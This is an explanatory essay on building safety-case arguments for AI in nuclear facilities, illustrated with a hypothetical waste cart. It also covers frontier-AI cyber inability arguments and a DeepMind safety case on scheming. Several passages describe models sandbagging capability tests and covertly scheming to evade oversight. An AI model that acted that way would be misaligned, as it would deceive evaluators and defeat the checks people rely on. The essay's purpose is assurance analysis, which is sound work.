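Real projects combine these steps. A team might test version 1 in a simulator and then deploy version 2 at a second site, which takes three substitutions. Each can look harmless on its own, but their combined effect may not be. Suppose the cart stops 0.5 metres short of a person in the simulator, and the team accepts that the real floor, the second site and the new version could each reduce that margin by up to 0.2 metres. In the worst case, the reductions total 0.6 metres and the cart hits the person. The side-claims therefore need to state how large a difference they allow, and someone needs to add the differences up.

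### Proxy tasks for real cyberattacks

Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, have used substitution between claims that are much further apart. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) outlines what it calls an inability argument, that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it isn't capable enough to help attackers. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI, since renamed the AI Security Institute), offered the template as a proof of concept.

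The template begins by decomposing cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. The side-claim for this step is true by logic alone, because every attack is one or the other. The template then decomposes the conventional attacks into risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the AI helps a "technical non-expert" find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice" could. Developers need to test only the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to be dangerous in the others. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that this step is inductive, since its conclusion is only probable.

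Developers can't test the main example by letting amateurs attack a power station, so the template substitutes capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. One set covers finding weaknesses and the other covers exploiting them. If the model scores below a threshold on both sets, the developer concludes that it can't give the amateur that much help in a real attack.

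Unlike the cart, which had to pass its tests, this model has to fail them. The argument needs the side-claim "if the model fails the challenges, it can't provide dangerous help", which is logically the same as "if it could provide dangerous help, it would pass the challenges". A challenge that is too easy only causes false alarms, but one that is too hard, or hard in an irrelevant way, is dangerous because a harmful model might fail it. For example, a model might be poor at solving puzzles alone but very good at explaining to a beginner why an attack tool keeps crashing.

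Goemans and colleagues split this side-claim into two parts. The tasks must be strong indicators of real ability, and the thresholds must match what attackers at each level can do. They suggest supporting both parts with expert opinion and with experiments in which people of known skill attempt the tasks. They assume a third claim, that nothing else about the tasks matters, without evidence. They also list some defeaters, or reasons for doubt. Commercial pressure might lead developers to choose tasks their model does badly on, and scores on separate tasks might not capture what a model can do when it combines skills.

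A low score may understate what the model can do. The testers may not have given the model good enough tools or instructions, or the model may have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. The developer therefore needs a further side-claim that the score reflects the best the model can do.

It is still unsettled whether proxy tasks can support so much. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns that performance on them doesn't reliably predict real outcomes, especially when people and AI work together. The paper proposes measuring how similar tasks are and requiring a proxy to predict results on other tasks within a set range of similarity before its findings are extended further. One suggested standard is an R² above 0.25 on new data, which roughly means that proxy scores account for more than a quarter of the variation in the other scores. This is much better than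 assuming that a proxy is adequate, but it could leave almost three quarters of the variation unexplained. Extending the findings to a harmful task that no one can ethically run would also still be an inductive inference.

### What happened to the cyber argument

The inability argument soon became hard to make because models began to pass the tests, not because of the side-claim. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 announcement, reported that success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, the model solved about 95% of tasks at the technical non-expert level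 and about 85% at the apprentice level, the two levels in the template's main example. A developer could hardly use the template to argue that such a model could not raise an amateur to apprentice level.

By May, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were completing nearly 100% of the longest tasks in one of AISI's test suites, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). This left the institute little room to measure more capable models.

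AISI also built cyber ranges, simulated networks where an attack takes many connected steps, which are more realistic than isolated challenges. The hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates a well-defended company network with no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports results from December 2026, in which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

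Concluding that these models could break into any well-defended company would be a new substitution, of the range for a real network, and would need its own side-claim. Several facts count against this substitution. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre accordingly warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. The Centre also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, so not every difference counts against the substitution.

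Like the cart that stopped at 0.45 metres, a model that gets the wrong test result may still be acceptable. The developer has lost one argument for its safety and needs another. Goemans and colleagues mention two candidates: that safeguards prevent the model from causing harm, or that the model behaves well even though it could cause harm.

### People as stand-ins for AI

Another inability case shows how a substitution can pass unnoticed. In 2025 Google DeepMind published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. One premise was that a scheming AI would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI under comparable oversight would need comparable skill.

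This puts employees in the place of an AI. It needs the side-claim that oversight works as well on AI as on people, which would be false if, for instance, the AI produced work faster than anyone could review it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) presents the findings of six reviewers, who spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They praised its clarity but found side-claims missing, and they judged the premise about employees to be an intuitive analogy with little evidence.

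The reviewers also looked for counterexamples among humans. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither involved stealth. The second example is weaker than the reviewers suggest, because they had defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion (or at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties), and Knight Capital lost less than half that amount. DeepMind could also reply that both were accidents, while its argument concerned deliberate harm. But the CrowdStrike failure refutes the broad premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. An AI with the same access could presumably make the same kind of change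 on purpose.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sets out an argument of the same form but labels the substitutions, so a reviewer can challenge each one separately. One treats oversight as equally effective for AI and humans, and another treats AI and humans as equally stealthy. The paper says that any future versions of the case are expected to omit the inability argument altogether.

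## Showing that the requirements are sufficient

SR1 is the claim that a system is acceptable if it meets R. It depends on CR1, the claim that the requirements for safety, security and environmental impact are sufficiently defined. ONR and the Environment Agency left open what would make them sufficient. The 2021 defence templates are the best guide. Bloomfield and colleagues expected their approach to work for properties such as security too, with different lower-level claims.

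### Four tests of a set of requirements

Under the templates, requirements are sufficient if they are well-defined, complete and valid. Well-defined requirements are clear, consistent and possible to check. A complete set covers every relevant safety issue throughout the system's life, including maintenance and disposal. A valid set reduces the risk until it is tolerable and ALARP. The templates treat feasibility as part of being well-defined, but it is worth testing separately. Requirements are feasible if engineers can build something that meets them and still does its job.

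Suppose that people sometimes step out of a doorway 1 metre in front of the waste cart. At a speed of v metres per second, the cart travels 0.5v metres while it reacts and another 0.4v² metres while it brakes. Its engineers might try several requirements:

- "The cart takes care near doorways." This addresses the right danger, but nobody can test it, so it isn't well-defined.
- "The cart passes doorways at no more than 1 metre per second." Anyone with a stopwatch can check this, but it isn't valid. The cart needs 0.9 metres to stop, which leaves only 10 centimetres between it and the person.
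- "The cart passes doorways at no more than 0.5 metres per second." The cart now stops in 0.35 metres, leaving 65 centimetres. This is well-defined and, for this hazard, valid.
- "The cart passes doorways at no more than 0.01 metres per second." This is safer still, but the cart would take five minutes to cover 3 metres and couldn't deliver its drums on time, so it isn't feasible.

Even with the third version, the set is incomplete if no requirement deals with the cart's battery catching fire next to a drum.

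Bloomfield and colleagues remark that a set of requirements can be valid but incomplete. This makes sense if validity concerns only the hazards that the analysts found and completeness concerns whether they found them all. Otherwise the remark is odd, because requirements that omit battery fires don't make the risk tolerable. A licensee would do well to argue for validity and completeness separately under CR1, because they need different evidence.

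Validity also depends on assumptions about people. One example in the templates is the assumption that pedestrians always use crossings. According to the templates, developers should also consider how people will change their behaviour around an autonomous system. For example, workers who learn that the cart always stops may become more willing to step in front of it.

### Finding the hazards

Most of the evidence for completeness comes from hazard analysis, in which engineers identify possible accidents, the situations that could lead to them, the causes of those situations and the available controls. They can then draw up a matrix with a row for each hazard and a column for each requirement. An empty row means that a requirement is missing. But the matrix can't reveal missing requirements for hazards that the analysis failed to identify.

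The templates therefore include six claims about the analysis itself. The first three are that it used suitable criteria for judging risk, a suitable process and suitably qualified people, and the others are that it identified all the relevant scenarios, credible causes and potential controls. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that nobody can demonstrate completeness with certainty except in trivial cases. A licensee can still show that it made every reasonable effort.

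Developers also check their requirements against law, policy and published standards. There is so little established practice for AI that a developer could comply with all of these and still miss something important.

Aviation's accident record is a good reason to spend effort on showing that the requirements are sufficient. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. They trace all the assurance failures behind such accidents to requirements validation, the step that checks whether the safety requirements deal with every hazard. Their main example is the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, whose developers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. They expect verification to be difficult for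 AI as well, so its good record in aviation gives AI developers little reassurance.

New protections can create new hazards, so engineers have to repeat the analysis until its results stop changing. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a fire suppression system, which can itself fail. In the cart's corridor, the safety team's sprinklers might put out a battery fire but also wash radioactive material into a drain, creating a new problem for the environmental team.

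### What AI adds to the analysis

An AI component can fail even when nothing is broken. A model expected to detect people 90% of the time will miss them the other 10%, and an analyst who looks only for broken parts will overlook these failures. Bloomfield and colleagues list other causes of failure, including biased training data, unexpected inputs, slow responses and overtraining (fitting the training examples so closely that the model does badly on new ones).

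According to Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for ONR, AI can fail in such surprising ways that it is hard to be confident any failure analysis is complete. Unexpected behaviour is also more likely on inputs that the training data represents poorly, such as those produced when another component fails. A flickering lamp might be only a nuisance to a human driver, but it could stop the cart's model from detecting anyone. Analysts therefore have to consider combinations of faults they might otherwise dismiss as minor.

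Engineers can make this more manageable by starting from the model's outputs. They can't list every image that might confuse the cart's model, but the cart can only steer, speed up and slow down. For each action, they can list what could go wrong (too late, too much, in the wrong direction, for no reason) and ask what harm would follow. If late braking could crush someone's foot, they might require a bumper switch that cuts the power. This approach fits the regulators' advice to assume that a consequential AI component will fail. It would work much less well for a model that writes free text, because its outputs can be wrong in far more ways.

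ONR and the Environment Agency also want a hazard analysis for each way of deploying the system. In one mode of the robotic glovebox, a person moves the arms remotely and the AI makes the controls resist when a collision is likely. The hazards include resistance at the wrong moment and an operator who relies on resistance that never comes. In another mode, the AI moves the arms and a person supervises from a distance, so the analysis has to cover whether that person can notice a mistake and take over in time. A complete set of requirements for the first mode could easily omit some that the second needs.

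The regulators include slower effects in this analysis, such as staff losing their skills because the AI does the work. At a site where staff are expected to take over when the AI fails, skill loss is a safety hazard and needs a requirement, perhaps for regular practice without the AI.

### Requirements for machine learning

A complete specification for a thermostat could be to turn the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21. Nobody can specify "brake for people" as completely, because the variety of possible camera images is practically unlimited. Adelard observes that if designers could state the correct behaviour for every input, they could probably do the job without AI.

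The written requirement is therefore general and does not settle some difficult cases. The cart might meet a mannequin, a reflection in a steel door or a pair of legs behind a drum. Two engineers could disagree about which of these count as people, and a model could satisfy the wording yet behave in a way neither wanted. ONR warns that when requirements are incomplete, risk assessors lack a clear reference point, which makes failures harder to identify.

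Training data supplies much of the missing detail. Bloomfield and colleagues treat it as the model's low-level functional requirements and compare it to an engineering model from which a tool generates code. A mistake in the dataset is then a mistake in the requirements. If an engineer writes "detect people" but everyone in the training images is standing, the model is trained to a requirement closer to "detect standing people", which nobody approved.

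A review of R must therefore include the dataset. Reviewers would check that the labels are correct and consistent, and that the images match the corridor's lighting and the workers' clothing. The proportions needn't match real life. Crouching people may be rare in the corridor, but the developers might include many images of them so that the model has enough examples to learn from.

Traceability is also poor. In conventional software, an engineer can often trace a requirement through the design to particular lines of code and their tests. In a neural network, the engineer can trace "detect kneeling people" to a group of training images, some test cases and the network as a whole, but not to the parameters that implement it. The model may detect 200 particular kneeling people in tests, but the engineer can't inspect the mechanism to find out whether it will detect others.

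Bloomfield and colleagues suggest compensating with more tests or rewriting the requirement to state which cases the model can and can't detect. A requirement to detect standing people within 5 metres is easier to support, but the site then has to protect kneeling people, perhaps by stopping the cart during floor repairs. The people who accept the risk and those who use the cart need to know about such limits.

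### False alarms and misses

Many models produce a score, and engineers choose the threshold at which the system acts on it. A lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms. ONR calls this choice the operating point and expects dutyholders to consider it when they define the requirements.

One use in ONR's 2026 sandbox was checking weld radiographs for defects. One AI component would separate films with defects from those without, and a second would decide which defects needed action. A radiographer would review every film flagged for action but only a sample of those that the AI cleared. The radiographer would therefore check every false alarm but would usually not see a film on which the AI had missed a defect.

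Suppose 20 films in a batch of 1,000 show unacceptable defects. At one threshold, the system clears 3 of the bad films and flags 60 good ones. At a lower threshold, it clears 1 bad film and flags 250 good ones. The first setting produces fewer errors in total, 63 against 251, but it leaves more bad welds in the plant. Overall accuracy is a poor basis for the requirement, because a system that cleared every film would be 98% accurate.

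If R contains only "identify defective welds", the developer will choose the threshold, perhaps by accepting a software default. A better requirement limits both misses and false alarms. The limit on misses depends on the harm a bad weld could do and on what else might catch it, such as a pressure test. The limit on false alarms depends on how many films the radiographers can review properly. If no threshold satisfies both limits, the requirement isn't feasible with that model, and the licensee needs a better model or another way to catch the missed defects.

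The cautious direction isn't always obvious. Adelard gives the example of a facial recognition system that designers bias towards denying access. This suits the security team, but the safety team may object if a locked door keeps a rescuer from an injured worker.

### Causal models and the claim of completeness

People who claim completeness usually rely on experts having thought of everything. One proposed improvement is to build an explicit model of what causes what. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, contrasts this with a model that only predicts. A predictive model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but a safety team needs to know how worse visibility would affect safety, which requires knowing the causes.

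In the cart's corridor, steam from cleaning might reduce visibility. The model would then detect people later, leaving the cart less distance to brake. Once the team has drawn this chain as a diagram, it can look for a requirement that controls each link, such as a ban on driving during cleaning. A reviewer can use the diagram to check the claim "every cause in this diagram has a requirement or a reason for not having one", but has no similar way to check "we have thought of everything".

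*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* proposes a formal, machine-verifiable version that combines rules, probabilities and causal links. Engineers would use it to trace hazards to safety requirements. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) takes a related approach to training data. It defines a complete dataset as one that covers the scenarios relevant to the safety goals. The method converts the causal links in a fault tree into a Bayesian network, which attaches probabilities to the links between variables, and uses the network to calculate how complete the dataset is. By this measure, another thousand pictures of an empty, well-lit corridor might add nothing, while a few dozen with steam could fill a gap.

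In a 2026 paper that builds on the work on structural causal world models, the safety researcher Burton argues that causal models can make completeness claims more rigorous but leave some uncertainty. This seems right, because engineers who were never told about the steam would leave it out of their causal diagram, and they could check every link without discovering the problem. The world-models paper also takes its examples from autonomous driving, so a nuclear licensee would have to show that the method works for its own hazards.

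### Data, models and software from suppliers

The security requirements have to cover what happened before the system reached the site. A licensee might buy a model from one company that trained it on images from a second company, using free software from a third. Someone at any of these companies could have tampered with the product. Testing may not reveal this, because a model could behave normally on every test image and fail only when an image contains a sticker the attacker chose.

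In its 2026 findings, ONR therefore calls for "rigorous provenance" for all third-party data, models and software. Provenance is the record of where something came from and what has happened to it since. In the cart's R, this might become a requirement to record the origin, version and later changes of every dataset, model and software library, and to reject any without such a record. ONR regards this as a continuing duty, so a single check at purchase isn't enough.

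ONR also considers it feasible to demonstrate security only if suppliers are strictly checked. Suppliers may not cooperate fully, because the details of their models and training data are valuable intellectual property. If a supplier refuses to disclose them, the licensee can look for another supplier or build the model itself, but it can't transfer its legal accountability. It makes sense to settle what the supplier will disclose before signing the contract. The weld system and the waste sludge characterisation system from the 2026 sandbox were both developed in-house, so they provide little evidence of how far outside suppliers would cooperate.

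Good provenance doesn't show that a dataset is any good. A perfectly documented dataset from an honest supplier may still contain hundreds of wrong labels.

### Gaps between the three areas

Dividing CR1 into safety, security and environmental requirements needs a side-claim that no necessary requirement is missing from all three. The wrong labels show how one could be missed. The security team looks for tampering and finds none, while the safety team begins its analysis with the finished model. Each team has done its job as it understands it, but nobody has required a check of the labels.

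Disposing of the cart could create another gap. The environmental team plans to treat the contaminated cart as radioactive waste, while the security team considers only attacks on a working cart. If nobody requires workers to erase the cart's memory, the site could send away a detailed map of where it keeps its drums.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe safety as concerning harm that a system does to its environment, and security as concerning harm that the environment does to the system. Pollution is already a safety matter under these definitions, so the three areas still overlap. Overlap mostly wastes effort, but a gap can make CR1 false. To look for gaps, a licensee could use one hazard analysis for all three teams and give every finding a named owner, including those no team wants.

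One system must also be able to meet all three sets of requirements at once. If the sets contradict each other, no system can meet R. SR1 would then be only vacuously true, and the argument would fail at C1.1. The licensee might not discover the contradiction until it had built the system, so the case should address consistency under CR1.

### An urgent security patch

Some conflicts are invisible on an ordinary day. Suppose that the cart has these two requirements:

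- **Safety**: The cart carries drums only with software that has passed a full set of 500 stopping trials, which takes six weeks.
- **Security**: Staff install any critical security patch within seven days of its release.

Both are clear and reasonable on their own. Then the supplier announces a flaw in the cart's network software that an attacker could use to take control of the cart. If staff install the patch, the safety validation no longer applies to the cart's software, but if they wait for the trials, the cart stays open to attack for six weeks.

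The safety team's concern is legitimate. A patch that delayed the camera images by 0.4 seconds would increase the cart's stopping distance near a doorway from 0.35 to 0.55 metres. If a person stepped out 1 metre ahead, the cart would stop 0.45 metres away from them, which is less than the 0.5 metres R requires. An update can also do harm on a much larger scale, as the CrowdStrike crash showed.

The two requirements don't strictly contradict each other, because staff could install the patch and park the cart until it passes the trials. But workers would then have to move the drums by hand for six weeks and receive the radiation dose that the cart was supposed to spare them, which might well be the worse outcome for safety.

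A better resolution is probably to match the size of the retest to what the patch affects. ONR accepts that not every change needs complete revalidation and wants dutyholders to have a proportionate way of assessing what a change affects. If the patch alters only the network software and the model file is identical, the engineers might repeat the timing tests and a few dozen stopping trials in two days. This shorter retest wouldn't be enough for a security fix that retrained the model because, as Adelard explains, retraining can affect behaviour on every input.

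The licensee could therefore rewrite the requirements so that, when a supplier announces a critical flaw, staff disconnect the cart from the network the same day and run it on a fixed route. They would install the patch within seven days, with the cart parked, and return the cart to normal service once it passes the tests the impact assessment requires. The environmental team would need to agree to the fixed route, in case it passes an open drain.

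This decision has to appear in several places in the argument. The new wording belongs in the safety and security requirements. The side-claim that one system can meet all three sets should refer to the decision, which makes the claim true in this case. The argument that the requirements are valid has to cover why the remaining risk is acceptable, including the risk from leaving the cart unpatched for a few days.

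Many projects would issue a waiver instead. Bloomfield and colleagues describe waivers as normal practice and give the example of relaxing privacy or security rules for training data to make a system as safe as possible. A well-justified waiver may be sensible engineering, but it fits this argument badly. If R still requires 500 trials and the cart has passed only 30, C1.1 is false, however good the reasons for the waiver. Changing R keeps C1.1 accurate and means someone has to defend SR1 again for the new version. The licensee would also need evidence under CF1 that staff do disconnect the cart when a warning arrives.

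## Splitting the claim by time

C1.1, "System S meets Requirements R", has no date in the published diagram. A licensee needs it to hold throughout the system's life. For example, a waste cart that stops in time on its first day must still do so in its third year. The time split divides the claim into CD1, that the system meets R initially, and CF1, that it meets R in the future.

Let M(S,R,t) stand for "S meets R at time t". If the system's life runs from t₀ to t₂ and the initial period ends at t₁, the step is:

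- **CD1**: M(S,R,t) for every t from t₀ to t₁
- **CF1**: M(S,R,t) for every t from t₁ to t₂
- **Side-claim**: These two periods cover the whole life, and the case states where each begins and ends.
- Therefore **C1.1**: M(S,R,t) for every t from t₀ to t₂

The split by time is deductive, and once the case states when each period begins and ends, the side-claim is almost trivially true. The published diagram leaves these boundaries out. The periods can overlap without harm, but the argument fails if there is a gap between them. Suppose the cart's designers take "initially" to mean the day it passes its factory trials, and the site's operators take "the future" to begin when it carries its first drum. If the cart sits in an unheated warehouse for the five months between those events and loses battery capacity, neither team's claim covers the damage.

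The end of the period needs the same care. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that the future is finite, because someone eventually has to retire the system, and they count disposal among the changes CF1 must address. If the operators end the period at the cart's last journey, the case doesn't cover the contaminated machine while it waits for disposal.

### Where "initially" ends

Bloomfield and colleagues say CD1 means "at deployment", which could be factory acceptance, commissioning on site or the first real operation. The choice affects the evidence. At the factory, faults are cheap to fix, but the cart has never been in its corridor. ONR and the Environment Agency warn that training data includes assumptions about conditions such as lighting and temperature, and that the real site has to match them. They suggest that some tests traditionally done at factory acceptance may have to wait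 until site acceptance.

Putting the boundary too late causes a different problem. ONR suggests that extra protection may be appropriate during commissioning and early operation, until people understand the risks better. For the cart, this might be a worker who walks beside it for three months with a hand on a stop button. If the initial period lasts exactly those three months, CD1 covers the cart only while it has an escort, so even thorough proof of CD1 could give little reason to believe CF1, which covers the cart after the escort is gone.

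The best boundary is probably the date of entry into service, after the site tests. A record should list the exact model file, software, sensors and protections in place that day. Removing the escort is then a change that CF1 has to cover. A fleet needs more than one date because, as Bloomfield and colleagues note, operators may roll out an update in stages and run several versions at once.

The three-part safety case of UK defence has the same ambiguity. Bloomfield and colleagues match its requirements part to SR1, its design part to CD1 and its in-service part to CF1, but they call the match only broad. For example, they put proper installation in the in-service part, along with monitoring, maintenance and operation, yet a crookedly mounted camera would make CD1 false on the day the cart enters service. The defence parts are divided more by subject than by time. A licensee can use either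 arrangement, provided that someone checks how the camera is mounted.

### Changes already made and changes that may come

When a system enters service, everything CF1 covers is still in the future. By the cart's fourth year, three years of that "future" have passed. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore use "future" in two senses. The first covers changes already made, with the case as a "living document" that people review and reissue after each design change. The second covers changes that may still come, such as obsolete parts, new legislation or newly found vulnerabilities.

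Suppose the site has replaced the cart's camera twice by year four. Engineers can examine the present camera and its test results just as they examined the original, so this part of CF1 now has the same kind of support as CD1. But the manufacturer might stop making the camera in year seven. Nobody can test a replacement that doesn't exist yet, so the licensee can show at most that it has a way of choosing and checking one. As the years pass, records can replace more of the original forecast in CF1, but only if someone keeps them and reissues the case to include them.

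The templates use another time split lower down, on the claim that the licensee can accommodate changes to the system. It sorts changes into immediate ones, such as component failures and attacks, medium-term ones, such as security updates, and long-term ones, such as new regulations. Although it is called a time split, it groups changes by how urgently they need a response, not by when they occur. A motor that fails in year nine still needs an immediate response. The side-claim must therefore be that every change falls into one of these classes of urgency, and showing that the periods cover the system's life would not support it.

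### Evidence about the future

CD1 is about a machine that engineers can examine now. Their tests are only a sample, so CD1 can be wrong, but anyone who doubts it can ask for another test. CF1 includes the cart's condition in year eight, which nobody can test, so its evidence has to come from trends and from the arrangements people have made to deal with them.

For example, the cart passes doorways at 0.5 metres per second and stops in 0.35 metres. R requires it to stop at least 0.5 metres short of a person who steps out 1 metre ahead, so the stopping distance can grow by 15 centimetres before the cart no longer meets R. If monthly checks show the distance growing by 1 centimetre a month, this margin will last 15 months. A rule that staff replace the brake pads every six months would limit the growth to about 6 centimetres.

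The measurement of 0.35 metres supports CD1. CF1 needs the trend, the rule, evidence that staff follow the rule, and some reason to think that the wear won't speed up. CF1 is also much easier to refute than to establish, because a single afternoon in year eight when it didn't hold would make it false, even after seven good years.

CD1 doesn't help much with this. On the first day, a cart with excellent new brakes produces the same results whether or not the brakes will wear out in a month. ONR therefore wants risk assessments to cover the use of the system over its lifetime, not just at one point in time.

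### Four ways to stop complying

A system that met its requirements at the start can stop meeting them because the system itself changes. ONR and the Environment Agency mention ageing motors, as well as hardware changes that alter timing or quantisation (how finely a digital system rounds its measurements). The cart's model file might be identical to the one that passed every test, but if someone fits a new camera that rounds brightness more coarsely, the model receives different numbers.

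A system's surroundings can also change while the system itself stays the same. Someone might replace the corridor's lamps, or a second autonomous vehicle might start using it. The regulators also count changes in an organisation's culture as changes of this kind. If new staff treat the cart's warning tone as background noise, they won't meet the requirement to keep clear when it sounds, even if the cart has no fault.

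Attackers can learn something new even when the system and its surroundings stay the same. Accepted standards can also change as other people learn. The regulators give the example of defects in graphite, which people may come to tolerate more or less over time. ONR also notes that what counts as BAT changes with technology and with economic and social factors, and that a novel technique may in time become good practice. For example, a second camera that seems extravagant now might be standard at competent sites in a decade.

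Keeping these causes separate is useful because different people have to look for them. A mechanic can find a worn motor, and a supervisor with a light meter can find a dim corridor, but neither would discover a new attack or a new standard by inspecting the cart, however often. Someone has to follow developments outside the site and have the authority to act on them.

### A controller with 1024-bit RSA keys

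Suppose the cart entered service in 2012. Its controller accepts a route change only if the message carries a digital signature from one of two named terminals. The terminals sign with RSA, which uses a private key to make signatures and a public key to check them. The public key contains a 1024-bit number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who can factor that number can work out the private key and sign route changes as if they came from a terminal.

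Researchers use a series of public challenge numbers to track how hard factoring is. *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) reported that an 829-bit number had been factored, using the equivalent of 2,700 years on a single powerful processor core. Eric Lu of the coding company Cognition broke that record on 3 September 2026 by factoring an 862-bit number. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, the main computation took about two weeks and used roughly $414,000 worth of computing. With help from AI coding agents, Lu moved a known algorithm to graphics processors and made its most expensive stage about ten times cheaper.

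The factoring record was broken again on 19 September. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the factors of an 896-bit number, which Weis found with Anthropic's model Claude. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Weis ran the work on idle graphics processors and that conventional computers still cannot break 2048-bit keys.

An attacker may not need to factor the key. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* describes a method that cuts the work of attacking a 1024-bit key from 2⁸⁰ operations to 2⁶⁵, a factor of about 33,000. This begins to put such keys within reach of a state. The method works only on RSA without padding, the fixed data that most systems add before signing, and the attacker has to make the device use its key billions of times, which a site would have a good chance of noticing.

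However, Google DeepMind's AI agents showed that padding stops protecting signatures if the attacker controls about half or more of the block being signed. According to *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), their attack takes less than a thousandth of the computing power needed to factor the key. The agents also found a way to factor many keys of the same length together, which cuts the computation needed for each additional 1024-bit key by a factor of about 30. Giving every cart its own 1024-bit key therefore protects a fleet less than it used to.

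None of this changed the site. The controller, its software and the corridor could all be as they were in 2012, when only the terminals could produce a valid route change. By late 2026, an outsider with a state's resources could plausibly produce one too. Whether the site must resist such an outsider depends on the government's design basis threat. If it must, and the outsider can forge a route change, CD1 was true and CF1 is now false.

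The licensee could have foreseen this. Schneier on Security's *768-bit Number Factored* quotes the team that factored a 768-bit number in December 2009. They thought academics could well factor a 1024-bit key within the next decade and advised phasing out such keys within three to four years. They were too pessimistic about the date, since the public record in 2020 was still 829 bits, but their advice was good. By then normal practice called for at least 2048 bits. Without a dated plan to replace the keys and hardware that could hold longer ones, a case written in 2012 did not properly support CF1, even while CF1 was still true.

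Trends in knowledge are also less dependable than trends in brake wear. The factoring record rose by 33 bits in more than six years, then by another 34 bits in 16 days. A licensee extrapolating from the earlier years would have expected the second rise to take until the 2030s. Arrangements for responding quickly to this kind of change are probably more useful than a precise forecast.

### SR1 has no date

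Under R, the cart accepts route changes only from two named terminals, so it fails CF1 if an outsider can forge a route change. Suppose the engineers had instead written, "The controller accepts only route changes signed with one of two 1024-bit RSA keys." The controller still does that in late 2026, so CF1 is true, and CD1 was true. But the cart is open to an attacker it has to resist, so C1 is false.

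The false claim is SR1, that any system meeting R is acceptable. It may have been true when the engineers wrote it, but it stopped being true when attackers learned to forge the signatures. The published diagram applies the time split only to C1.1, so it has nowhere to record this:

| | The requirements are enough | The system meets them |
|---|---|---|
| At entry into service | SR1 | CD1 |
| Later | No separate claim | CF1 |

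Changes in the accepted standard cause the same problem. If R requires the cart to "use the best available tray for containing leaks", CF1 can become false when a better tray comes on the market. If R names a particular tray, CF1 stays true and SR1 becomes false instead. Precise requirements are easier to test but more likely to become outdated.

The 2021 templates partly deal with this. Bloomfield and colleagues want requirements to be "up to date", meaning that they capture the behaviour needed at a given time, and their CF1 branch includes changes to the requirements. This suggests reading R as "whatever requirements are in force at the time" instead of as a fixed list. CF1 then makes better sense, but SR1 becomes a much stronger claim, because it has to hold for requirements that nobody has written yet. In ONR's 2026 sandbox, the claim that the requirements are "sufficiently defined"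 likewise had no date.

One way to repair SR1 is to make it refer to time. Let R(t) be the requirements in force at time t. SR1 becomes "at every time t in the system's life, a system that meets R(t) is acceptable at t". The author can then divide SR1 into a claim about entry into service and a claim about the period after it, as the diagram divides C1.1.

The other repair is to split by time before substituting:

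- **C1**: System S is acceptable throughout its life.
  - *Argument: time split*
    - S is acceptable initially.
      - *Argument: substitution*
        - S meets the initial requirements.
        - Side-claim: Meeting them is enough at that time.
    - S is acceptable in the future.
      - *Argument: substitution*
        - S meets the requirements in force at each later time.
        - Side-claim: Meeting them is enough at each of those times.

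Both repairs fill the empty cell in the table and lead to the same four claims. Dating SR1 is the smaller edit and suits a short project. For a three-month trial, the author could write that SR1 holds until the trial ends and that the cart stops work then unless someone has renewed the claim. Splitting first is probably better for a system that will run for decades. It puts the questions of whether the requirements are still good enough and whether the system still meets them side by side, where the people running the plant are more likely to see both.

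### Phased deployment

A time split can have more than two periods. ONR and the Environment Agency advise dutyholders to introduce consequential AI in phases, and each phase can have its own claim, requirements and description of S. The boundary between phases will often be a condition, such as "the review board has accepted the results of the trial", because nobody knows the date in advance. The side-claim is then that the system is always in one of the phases and that the case states the condition for moving between them, including moving back.

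The proposal for the sandbox's structural inspection application was to use the AI system first as an advisor, which recommends parts for inspection, and later as a supervisor. In the supervisor phase, nobody inspects a part if the system indicates that it doesn't need inspection.

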